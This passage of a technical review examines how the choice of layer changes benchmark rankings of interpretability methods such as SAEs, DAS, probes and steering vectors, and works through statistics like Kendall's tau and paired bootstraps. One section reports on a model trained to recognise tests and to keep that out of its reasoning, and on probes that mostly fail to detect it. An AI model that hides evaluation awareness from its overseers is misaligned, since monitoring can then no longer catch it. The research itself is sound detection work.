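Removing the latents that matched only the probe shifted the probe's reading by 0.24 in relative terms, compared with 0.05 for the shared latents, so a researcher who checked only the probe would have picked the wrong set.

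When Tiwari and colleagues chose 16 latents by combining each one's activation with its match to the probe, removing them flipped 17.6% of answers, compared with 6.1% for the 16 latents whose directions best matched the probe. The poor result for latents chosen by direction alone is therefore partly due to the selection rule.

*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that, across several methods and tasks, choosing the latents with the highest statistical scores is not the best way to steer. OpenAI warns on its alignment blog that the latents whose activations differ most between two models may not cause the difference in behaviour. It instead uses gradients to estimate each latent's effect on the output.

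Good causal evidence therefore supports the distinction between reading and driving. The claim that this distinction makes method rankings change with depth is more tentative, because it relies on Arad and colleagues' survey of two related models and on AxBench comparisons that didn't keep the concepts the same.

### Settings that suit only one layer

A method can also score lower at a new layer because its settings no longer fit. The clearest example is the size of a DAS subspace. If the model spreads a city's country over 200 dimensions at one layer, a 64-dimensional subspace may miss part of it and lower Cause. If the country takes up only 20 dimensions at another layer, the same subspace may also capture the city's language and lower Iso. Binary masking can switch on a different number of dimensions at each layer, so it should adapt more easily.

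Penalties can change strength without anyone changing the setting. A standard ReLU SAE minimises

$$\lVert h - \hat{h}\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_j |a_j|$$

where $\hat{h}$ is the rebuilt vector, $a_j$ are the latents, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily the training penalises active latents. Suppose activations are twice as long at a later layer and everything else is the same. The latents double, so the penalty doubles, but the squared error becomes four times as large. The same $\lambda$ now has half its former influence, and the SAE will tend to use more latents.

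For ReFT-r1 the effect runs in the opposite direction. Its training minimises

$$-\log p(\text{text}) + \lambda\sum_{i \notin \text{top } k} |a_i|, \qquad a_i = \text{ReLU}(h_i \cdot w)$$

where $a_i$ is the detection score of token $i$ and $w$ has length 1. Doubling the activations doubles the penalty, but the language-modelling term has no reason to double. The same $\lambda$ therefore has more influence at the later layer. In other words, keeping both penalties fixed could make an SAE less sparse while holding ReFT-r1's detection scores down more tightly.

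Researchers can avoid the SAE problem by rescaling activations before training or by using a TopK design, which sets the number of active latents directly. SAEBench also compares designs at similar numbers of active latents. Retuning $\lambda$ at every layer would avoid the problem for ReFT-r1.

Gao and colleagues show how to choose a subspace's size without fixing it in advance. To find the directions that affect answer letters, they tried 2, 4, 8 and 16 dimensions and kept the smallest number that captured at least 90% of the relevant gradients' squared length on validation data. They did this once per model, but the same rule would work at each layer. The resulting subspace held 15.4% of the steering vector's squared length and kept 96.3% of its effect on the letters, which suggests that a small subspace can be enough if it has the right directions.

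MIB uses a fixed subspace size for DAS, and AxBench uses a single learning rate per model for ReFT-r1, so a change in rankings between layers may come from settings that weren't tuned for the new layer. Neither benchmark tests this directly. To measure the effect, a researcher would run each method at the new layer twice, once with the old settings and once with settings tuned there. If retuning restores the old ranking, the reversal came from the settings rather than from what the model represents at that depth.

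### Two behaviours with opposite depth profiles

*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence against the idea that each method has a best depth that researchers could find once and reuse, although the explanations so far might suggest it. A model organism is a language model that researchers train to have an unusual behaviour so that they can test whether interpretability methods uncover it.

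The experiment used versions of OLMo2-1B, a 16-layer model, each trained to show one of three behaviours. One group makes false claims about baking cakes, one favours Italian food when food comes up, and one mentions submarines when the subject is military. Each steering vector is the trained model's activations minus the original model's, averaged over 10,000 prompts and responses.

They then added the vector while the trained model answered 20 prompts unrelated to the behaviour. Another language model read the steered and unsteered responses and guessed the hidden behaviour, and a grader scored the guess from 1 to 5. This tests whether steering reveals a behaviour, which differs from AxBench's task, but it uses the same kind of vector addition.

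Szablewski and colleagues steered at layers 7, 14 and 15. Steering for Italian food worked considerably better at layer 7, the middle layer, than at the later two, while steering for submarines worked better at the later layers. At each steering layer, the number of layers after the edit was the same for both behaviours, and the activations probably grew in much the same way, since the models share an architecture and a starting point. Neither factor can explain the opposite trends unless its effect depends on the behaviour.

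One possible reason is that the submarine behaviour depends on a few words, which a late edit can promote directly. A preference for Italian food covers many dishes and ingredients, so the model may need more layers to turn that preference into suitable text. The study's logit-lens results give this some support. The logit lens converts an activation directly into word predictions, as if no layers remained. Applied to the activation differences at layer 15, it gave submarine-related words up to 69% of the probability, depending on how the model was trained, but never gave words related to Italian food more than about 1%.

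The logit-lens results also show a sharp reversal between neighbouring layers, although it concerns ways of training the submarine model, not interpretability methods. In one version, trained only on example conversations about submarines, submarine words had 0.3% of the probability at layer 14, the lowest of the five versions compared, and 69% at layer 15, the highest.

Steering strength might explain part of the difference between the behaviours. For each model, Szablewski and colleagues used the largest coefficient that kept the text coherent, and these coefficients often differed between versions with the same behaviour. In an informal check, giving every version the smallest coefficient in its group tended to lower the high scores, while giving them all the largest didn't raise the low ones. They still say strength might explain differences between versions.

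The models are small, and three layers are too few to show how steering performance varies across the full depth of a model. Even so, the same steering method produced opposite trends in models with the same architecture. Steering would have looked best at layer 7 in a benchmark of Italian-food models, but near the output in a benchmark of submarine models.

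## How to choose layers and test whether a ranking holds

The best depth can vary with the method, the model and even the behaviour, so no benchmark can find one good layer and use it for everything. It needs a rule for choosing layers, and different rules can pick different winners from the same scores. Three invented methods show how:

| Method | Layer 5 | Layer 10 | Layer 15 | Layer 20 | Best layer | Average |
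|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 60 | 62 | 61 | 59 | 62 | 60.5 |
| Q | 40 | 50 | 75 | 45 | 75 | 52.5 |
| R | 45 | 68 | 66 | 50 | 68 | 57.3 |

P has the highest average score across layers, Q has the highest score at its best layer, and R scores highest on a benchmark that tests only layer 10. All three results are correct because each compares the methods by a different criterion.

### Four rules for choosing a layer

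Testing every method at one fixed layer shows which method is best there. This is the right rule when the layer is already decided for another reason. For example, a monitoring system may record only layer 20, or a researcher may have an SAE for only one layer. It is also the right rule for claims about what a model represents at a particular layer. The rule favours whichever method suits the chosen layer, so researchers should choose the layer before seeing any scores. If a researcher picks layer 15 after looking at Q's curve, Q wins. RAVEL's conflicting descriptions make it unclear whether something similar happened there with MDAS.

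A benchmark can instead test each method at its own best layer, chosen on validation data (examples used in neither training nor the final test). This estimates the performance available to a user who can choose the layer and has labelled examples to guide the choice. It favours methods like Q, which are very good at one depth and poor elsewhere, and methods whose developers searched hardest. It can also reward a layer where the task is trivial. For example, exchanging the whole vector at the end of the model scores 100 on MIB's answer variable.

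A method's average over layers is its expected score at a randomly chosen layer. Hardly anyone chooses layers at random, but the average is useful when there is no labelled data for comparing layers. It favours methods like P that work about equally well at every layer. It also depends on which layers are included. Without layer 5, R would average 61.3 and P 60.7, so R would rank above P.

The full curve shows every method's score at every layer, so readers can see where each method works and apply any of the other rules to it. It doesn't favour any method, but it also doesn't establish which is best, so readers can still pick the layer that suits their argument. DiffMean takes little compute to run at every layer because one pass through the model gives the vectors for all of them, while DAS and SAEs need separate training at each. For methods that need more compute, five evenly spaced depths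 would be a reasonable compromise.

For a general-purpose benchmark, the score at the layer chosen on validation data is probably the best headline number, because most users can choose their layer. The curve of scores across layers should appear next to it, since users who can't choose need to know how methods perform at other layers.

### Kendall's tau by hand

Wang and colleagues used Kendall's tau to compare rankings of SAEs, and it works equally well for rankings of methods. It is the share of pairs that are in the same order in both rankings minus the share that are in opposite orders.

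AxBench has eight methods that use Gemma's internal vectors for both detection and steering, which makes 28 pairs. For detection in Gemma-2-9B, Wu and colleagues' scores at layer 20 give the order ReFT-r1, DiffMean, probe, SAE-A, SSV, SAE, LAT, PCA. In that same order, the methods' ranks at layer 31 are

$$4,\ 2,\ 1,\ 3,\ 5,\ 7,\ 6,\ 8$$

A pair has changed order wherever a larger number comes before a smaller one. The 4 comes before 2, 1 and 3, the 2 comes before 1, and the 7 comes before 6. That makes five reversed pairs, so

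$$\tau = \frac{23 - 5}{28} \approx 0.64$$

For steering, the order at layer 20 is ReFT-r1, DiffMean, SAE, SAE-A, PCA, LAT, probe, SSV. At layer 31, the same methods rank 1, 2, 4, 3, 6, 5, 7, 8. Only two of the 28 pairs change order (SAE with SAE-A, and PCA with LAT), so tau is $(26 - 2)/28 \approx 0.86$.

Tau can also compare two rules applied to the same sweep, such as averaging over layers and taking the best layer. For the answer variable on ARC (Easy) in Gemma-2, Mueller and colleagues' averages rank the five methods as DAS, masking, PCA, SAE, whole vector. Ranking by best layer gives whole vector, masking, PCA, DAS, SAE. Six of the ten pairs change order, so tau is $(4 - 6)/10 = -0.2$. For the order variable in the same task and model, only the SAE and the whole vector swap places, so tau is 0.8 and the choice of rule changes the ranking far less.

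### Near ties and other problems with tau

Tau counts every reversal equally, however small the gaps. These are the seven reversals from the AxBench comparison, with the method that leads at layer 20 named first:

| Task | Pair | Lead at layer 20 | Lead at layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | ReFT-r1 over DiffMean | 0.011 | −0.052 |
| Detection | ReFT-r1 over probe | 0.033 | −0.073 |
| Detection | ReFT-r1 over SAE-A | 0.042 | −0.038 |
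| Detection | DiffMean over probe | 0.022 | −0.021 |
| Detection | SAE over LAT | 0.059 | −0.066 |
| Steering | SAE over SAE-A | 0.005 | −0.003 |
| Steering | PCA over LAT | 0.001 | −0.030 |

Both steering reversals involve methods that were practically tied at layer 20, and the SAE and SAE-A were still practically tied at layer 31. If a rerun happened to rank the SAE and SAE-A in the same order at both layers, tau would rise from 0.86 to 0.93 even though the methods hadn't changed.

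Tau also ignores changes of margin, such as the near disappearance of DiffMean's steering lead over the SAE at layer 31.

The choice of methods also matters, because including more weak ones can make a benchmark's ranking look more stable. PCA, LAT and the plain SAE score far below the other five detectors at both layers, so all 15 pairs between the two groups keep the same order. Among the top five alone, four of the ten pairs reverse and tau is only 0.2.

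Adding strong methods can have the same effect. Including prompting, LoReFT and LoRA in the steering comparison adds its most important reversal, between ReFT-r1 and LoRA. But tau still rises to 0.89, because most of the added pairs keep their order.

Two noisy rankings from the same layer would disagree, so a tau below 1 between layers doesn't show that depth changed anything. A useful check is to split the concepts at layer 20 into two random halves, rank the methods on each half and calculate tau between the two rankings. If repeated splits typically give about 0.85, then 0.86 between layers is no evidence of a depth effect. Rankings from half of the concepts are noisier than rankings from the full set, so a fair comparison would also use half of the concepts at layer 31.

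### A paired bootstrap over concepts

A bootstrap estimates how much a result depends on the particular concepts in the test. The researcher draws 500 concepts at random from the original 500, allowing repeats, and recalculates every method's average on that sample. Repeating this 10,000 times gives 10,000 estimates of the gap between any two methods, and the middle 95% of them form an approximate 95% interval for that gap.

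The bootstrap should be paired, which means that when a concept enters the sample, all the methods' scores on it enter together. Some concepts are hard for every method, and pairing stops this shared difficulty from adding noise to the gap. For $n$ concepts, the standard error of the gap between methods P and Q is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_P^2 + \sigma_Q^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_P\sigma_Q}{n}}$$

where $\sigma_P$ and $\sigma_Q$ are the standard deviations of their scores across concepts and $\rho$ is the correlation between those scores. Suppose both standard deviations are 0.20 and the correlation is 0.8. With 500 concepts, the standard error is 0.0057, compared with 0.0126 if the researcher ignored the pairing. A gap of 0.02 would look doubtful without pairing and convincing with it. Wu and colleagues already use the same idea when they compare detectors with a paired t-test.

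To test the effect of depth, the researcher needs the same concepts at both layers. For each concept $i$, let $G_{i,l}$ be P's score minus Q's at layer $l$. The quantity to bootstrap is the average of

$$G_{i,10} - G_{i,20}$$

which measures the layer-by-method interaction directly. If its interval excludes zero, the gap has changed with depth. A reversal needs stronger evidence, with the interval for the gap entirely above zero at one layer and entirely below zero at the other. If the interaction is clear but the same method is clearly ahead at both layers, only the margin has changed. In the remaining cases, the data can't settle whether the order changed.

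This test isn't possible with AxBench's published scores, because the concepts differ between layers.

The unit to resample depends on the benchmark. In RAVEL it should be the city, because several questions about Paris are likely to succeed or fail together, and treating them as independent would make the confidence interval too narrow. Repeated training runs are still necessary, because a bootstrap over concepts doesn't measure how much a score would change if the researcher retrained the method.

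A researcher who tests every pair will also find some differences by chance. Comparing eight methods in pairs at two layers gives 56 gaps. Even if all the methods were equally good, about three of the 95% intervals would be expected to exclude zero. The simplest protection is to name the few comparisons of interest in advance.

### The best of many layers looks too good

Suppose a method is equally good at all 32 layers of a model, with a true score of 70 at each. Every measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of one point. Some layers will score 71 or 72 by luck, and a researcher who reports the highest will report one of those. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the average overstatement depends on the number of layers searched:

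| Layers searched | Average overstatement |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.6 points |
| 10 | 1.5 points |
| 26 | 2.0 points |
| 32 | 2.1 points |

A method tested at 32 layers would therefore appear 1.5 points better than an equally good method tested at two.

In practice, errors at different layers are correlated, partly because neighbouring layers have similar vectors and partly because benchmarks usually ask the same questions at every layer. If the errors at any two layers had a correlation of $\rho$, the overstatement would be multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. With a correlation of 0.8, it would fall from 2.1 points to 0.9. The overstatement is also smaller if one layer is much better than the rest, because chance then rarely affects which layer scores highest.

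Searching the same number of layers for every method helps, but it still favors methods with flat curves. A method that is equally good at 13 layers has 13 chances to score high by luck, which inflates its score by about 1.7 points under the same assumptions. If a method has one outstanding layer, its score is hardly inflated, because the other layers are unlikely to beat that one by luck.

The bias is large enough to matter in MIB, where several of the gaps between methods are only one or two points. The standard error for a city attribute is about 1.4 points, and the search in Gemma-2 covers 26 layers and two token positions. In the worst case, where errors are independent and all sites are equally good, choosing the best site could inflate a score by about 3 points. The real figure is probably well below that.

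Choosing the layer on validation data and then scoring the method once on test data removes the inflation, because a lucky error on the validation data doesn't carry over to the test data. The researcher may sometimes choose a slightly worse layer this way, but so may a user who selects a layer on limited data.

MIB already has the data for this, with training, validation and public test sets for each task and a fourth, private set that people who submit methods never see. They could choose a layer on the validation set and receive a single score on the private one. For small tasks such as the object-colour questions, a researcher can pool the validation and test questions, divide them into five groups, choose the layer on four and score the fifth, then rotate until every group has been scored.

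Methods also need an equal search over settings other than the layer. Testing 26 layers, two tokens and four feature sizes gives 208 combinations, and each is another chance to find a better score. Mueller and colleagues say they did not search exhaustively for the best settings of any baseline. A thoroughly tuned new method could therefore beat the published baselines without being better, even if its layer is chosen on the validation set.

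### Choosing a probe's layer before the test

Layers can be selected on separate data even when the real test is on a different model. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) asked whether interpretability methods can detect that a language model has recognised a prompt as a test. They trained the 64-layer Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign in its answer when it recognises a test and to avoid mentioning this in its reasoning. The sign labels each response, and the methods have to predict it from activations that come before it.

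They built ten probes on the original model, before this training. To choose each probe's layer, they ran the original model on 800 prompts from eight other benchmarks and had another language model mark where the original model's reasoning mentioned being tested. For each probe at each of 11 token positions, they chose the layer with the highest AUROC on held-out prompts. They kept these layer choices fixed when they used the probes on the trained model for every benchmark.

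At the position just before the model begins its reasoning, the selected layers ranged from 5 to 57 across probes. One probe's selected layer ranged from 9 to 63 across the 11 positions. Any single fixed layer would have been far from the selected one for many probes.

Detection was poor despite the careful selection. The best probe has a median AUROC of 0.661 over four benchmarks when applied just before the reasoning, which Donnelly and colleagues consider the strongest position for probes. It scores 0.850 on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, and 0.794 on WildChat, a collection of real user conversations. On the two benchmarks built to contain signs of a test, it scores 0.512 and 0.527, hardly better than guessing.

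The best probe has a median of 0.661, compared with a chance level of 0.5. Donnelly and colleagues ran the same layer search on 12 neutral directions, and the 95th percentile of those directions' scores is 0.692. The best probe therefore scores within the range of directions that have nothing to do with evaluation. Across all ten probes and 11 positions, 8 of the 110 medians exceed the corresponding 95th percentile. Chance alone would produce five or six, so there is little evidence that the probes work as a group.

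The neutral directions average 0.523 at that position, close to the 0.5 expected when the layer is chosen on separate data. The percentile is high because the scores vary so much between directions. With only 12 directions it is a rough estimate, but still a much better standard than 0.5.

We can't tell from the experiment whether the probes fail because of their layer or their directions. Training may have changed where the model represents its recognition of a test, in which case a layer chosen on the original model would be wrong. A researcher could check by choosing layers on some of the trained model's labelled responses and testing the probes on the rest. If the scores stayed low, the layer would probably not be the problem.

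#### Unequal searches in the same study

Donnelly and colleagues also tested two methods with different selection rules, which makes the three methods hard to rank. The Jacobian Lens converts an activation into word predictions using an average linear approximation of the later layers. They averaged its readings over layers 24 to 58, a range taken from earlier work, so the labels did not affect the choice of layers. The Jacobian Lens's best median at the same position is 0.717, but that is the best result from 22 ways of scoring the words.

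The Activation Oracle is a copy of the model trained to answer questions about an activation. Donnelly and colleagues used the test benchmarks themselves to choose its best readout from 18 combinations of question and depth. With that readout, the oracle scores 0.632 with its training and 0.362 with the training switched off, which suggests that the training adds 0.270. When the untrained version also uses its own best readout of the 18, it scores 0.580 and the advantage falls to 0.052, so about four fifths of the apparent gain came from choosing the best readout for the trained version only.

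Their steering experiment had a fairer search and a better result. For each of five directions, they tried 11 groups of six layers at three strengths. They kept the combination that most changed how often the section sign appeared, provided that accuracy on a question set stayed within five points. For the best direction, they also searched further over strength. Steering towards "evaluation" with this direction raised the rate of the sign from 4.4% to 31.8% on the prompts used for selection, and from 14.8% to 37.5% on the separate WildChat test prompts. The gain was smaller on the test prompts (22.7 percentage points, compared with 27.4), but the chosen layers still worked on new data.

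For all five directions, the selected layers were earlier when steering towards "evaluation" than towards "deployment". Donnelly and colleagues used different prompts for the two searches, which may explain part of this difference. This difference is still a reason to select layers separately for adding a concept and suppressing it.

### A different layer for every token

The four rules all assign a layer to a method before it processes a text. Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeSAE*, choose a layer for each token instead and train one SAE on the selected vectors. For every layer $l$, they calculate

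$$s_l = \nabla_{h_l}\log p(\text{next token}) \cdot h_l$$

The gradient measures how sensitive the prediction is to the layer's vector $h_l$. The product estimates how much the log-probability of the next token would fall if the vector were zero. The method takes the vector from the layer with the highest score and inserts the SAE's reconstruction into the model at the same layer.

Zeng and colleagues standardise the scores across layers to keep differences in gradient size from biasing the selection, but this can't change which layer is chosen. For each token, they subtract the same mean from every layer's score and divide by the same standard deviation, so the highest score stays the highest. Any bias towards certain depths in the raw scores therefore remains.

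The tests used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, with layers 3 to 11 as candidates. The measure is the change in cross-entropy, the model's error in predicting the next token, when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activations. With 64 active latents, a TopK SAE at layer 11 raises the error by 0.10, and RouteSAE, which uses a trained router to choose a layer for each token, raises it by 0.11. ScopeSAE lowers it by 0.20, so the model apparently predicts better with the reconstruction than with the original activations.

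Zeng and colleagues attribute this to the SAE removing parts of the vector that don't help the prediction. But there may be a simpler explanation. In their main experiments, the rule that selects which layer to edit uses the actual next token, even at test time, although the vector itself depends only on earlier text, as they point out. This resembles choosing the best layer on the test data, separately for every token. A choice among nine layers can carry up to $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$ nats of information about the correct token (a nat is the usual unit of cross-entropy), so it could account for a gain of 0.20.

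The method would also work with a different target, such as the token to which the model assigns the highest probability. Running the main comparison with that target would show how much of the gain remains when the rule doesn't use the correct answer. The TopK SAE should also be tested at its best layer from 3 to 11, chosen on validation data, because ScopeSAE can use that whole range while the TopK SAE has only layer 11. The current result is interesting evidence about SAE training but a weak basis for choosing layers in a benchmark.

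Other automatic rules don't need the answer but can be unstable. LayerNavigator picks a steering layer by scoring how well the activations separate examples with and without a behaviour and how consistently pairs of examples point in the same direction. Le and Le (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Activation Steering in Large Language Models*, slightly reworded the examples without changing their meaning, and the selected layer moved by up to 17 positions. They designed the rewordings to make steering fail, so ordinary variation may cause smaller shifts.

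Whatever selection rule researchers use, they should therefore choose the layer again on each resampled validation set in the bootstrap. If the chosen layer varies but the test score hardly changes, the method has several good layers and the instability is harmless. If the score also varies, an interval calculated at one selected layer would be too narrow.

### What a benchmark table should state

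A reader can judge how far a ranking depends on depth if the table or its caption gives:

- the layers and token positions tested, with the model's total number of layers and whether numbering starts at 0 or 1;
- the rule that chose each reported layer, and the data used to choose it;
- the number of layers and other settings tried for each method, and whether the researchers retuned those settings at each layer;
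- each method's test score at its chosen layer and at one layer common to all methods, with a link to the full curve;
- the score of an edit that does nothing, or of neutral directions given the same layer search;
- a paired interval for each gap that supports a claim about the ranking, and the number of training runs behind it;
- whether the concepts or questions are the same at every layer.
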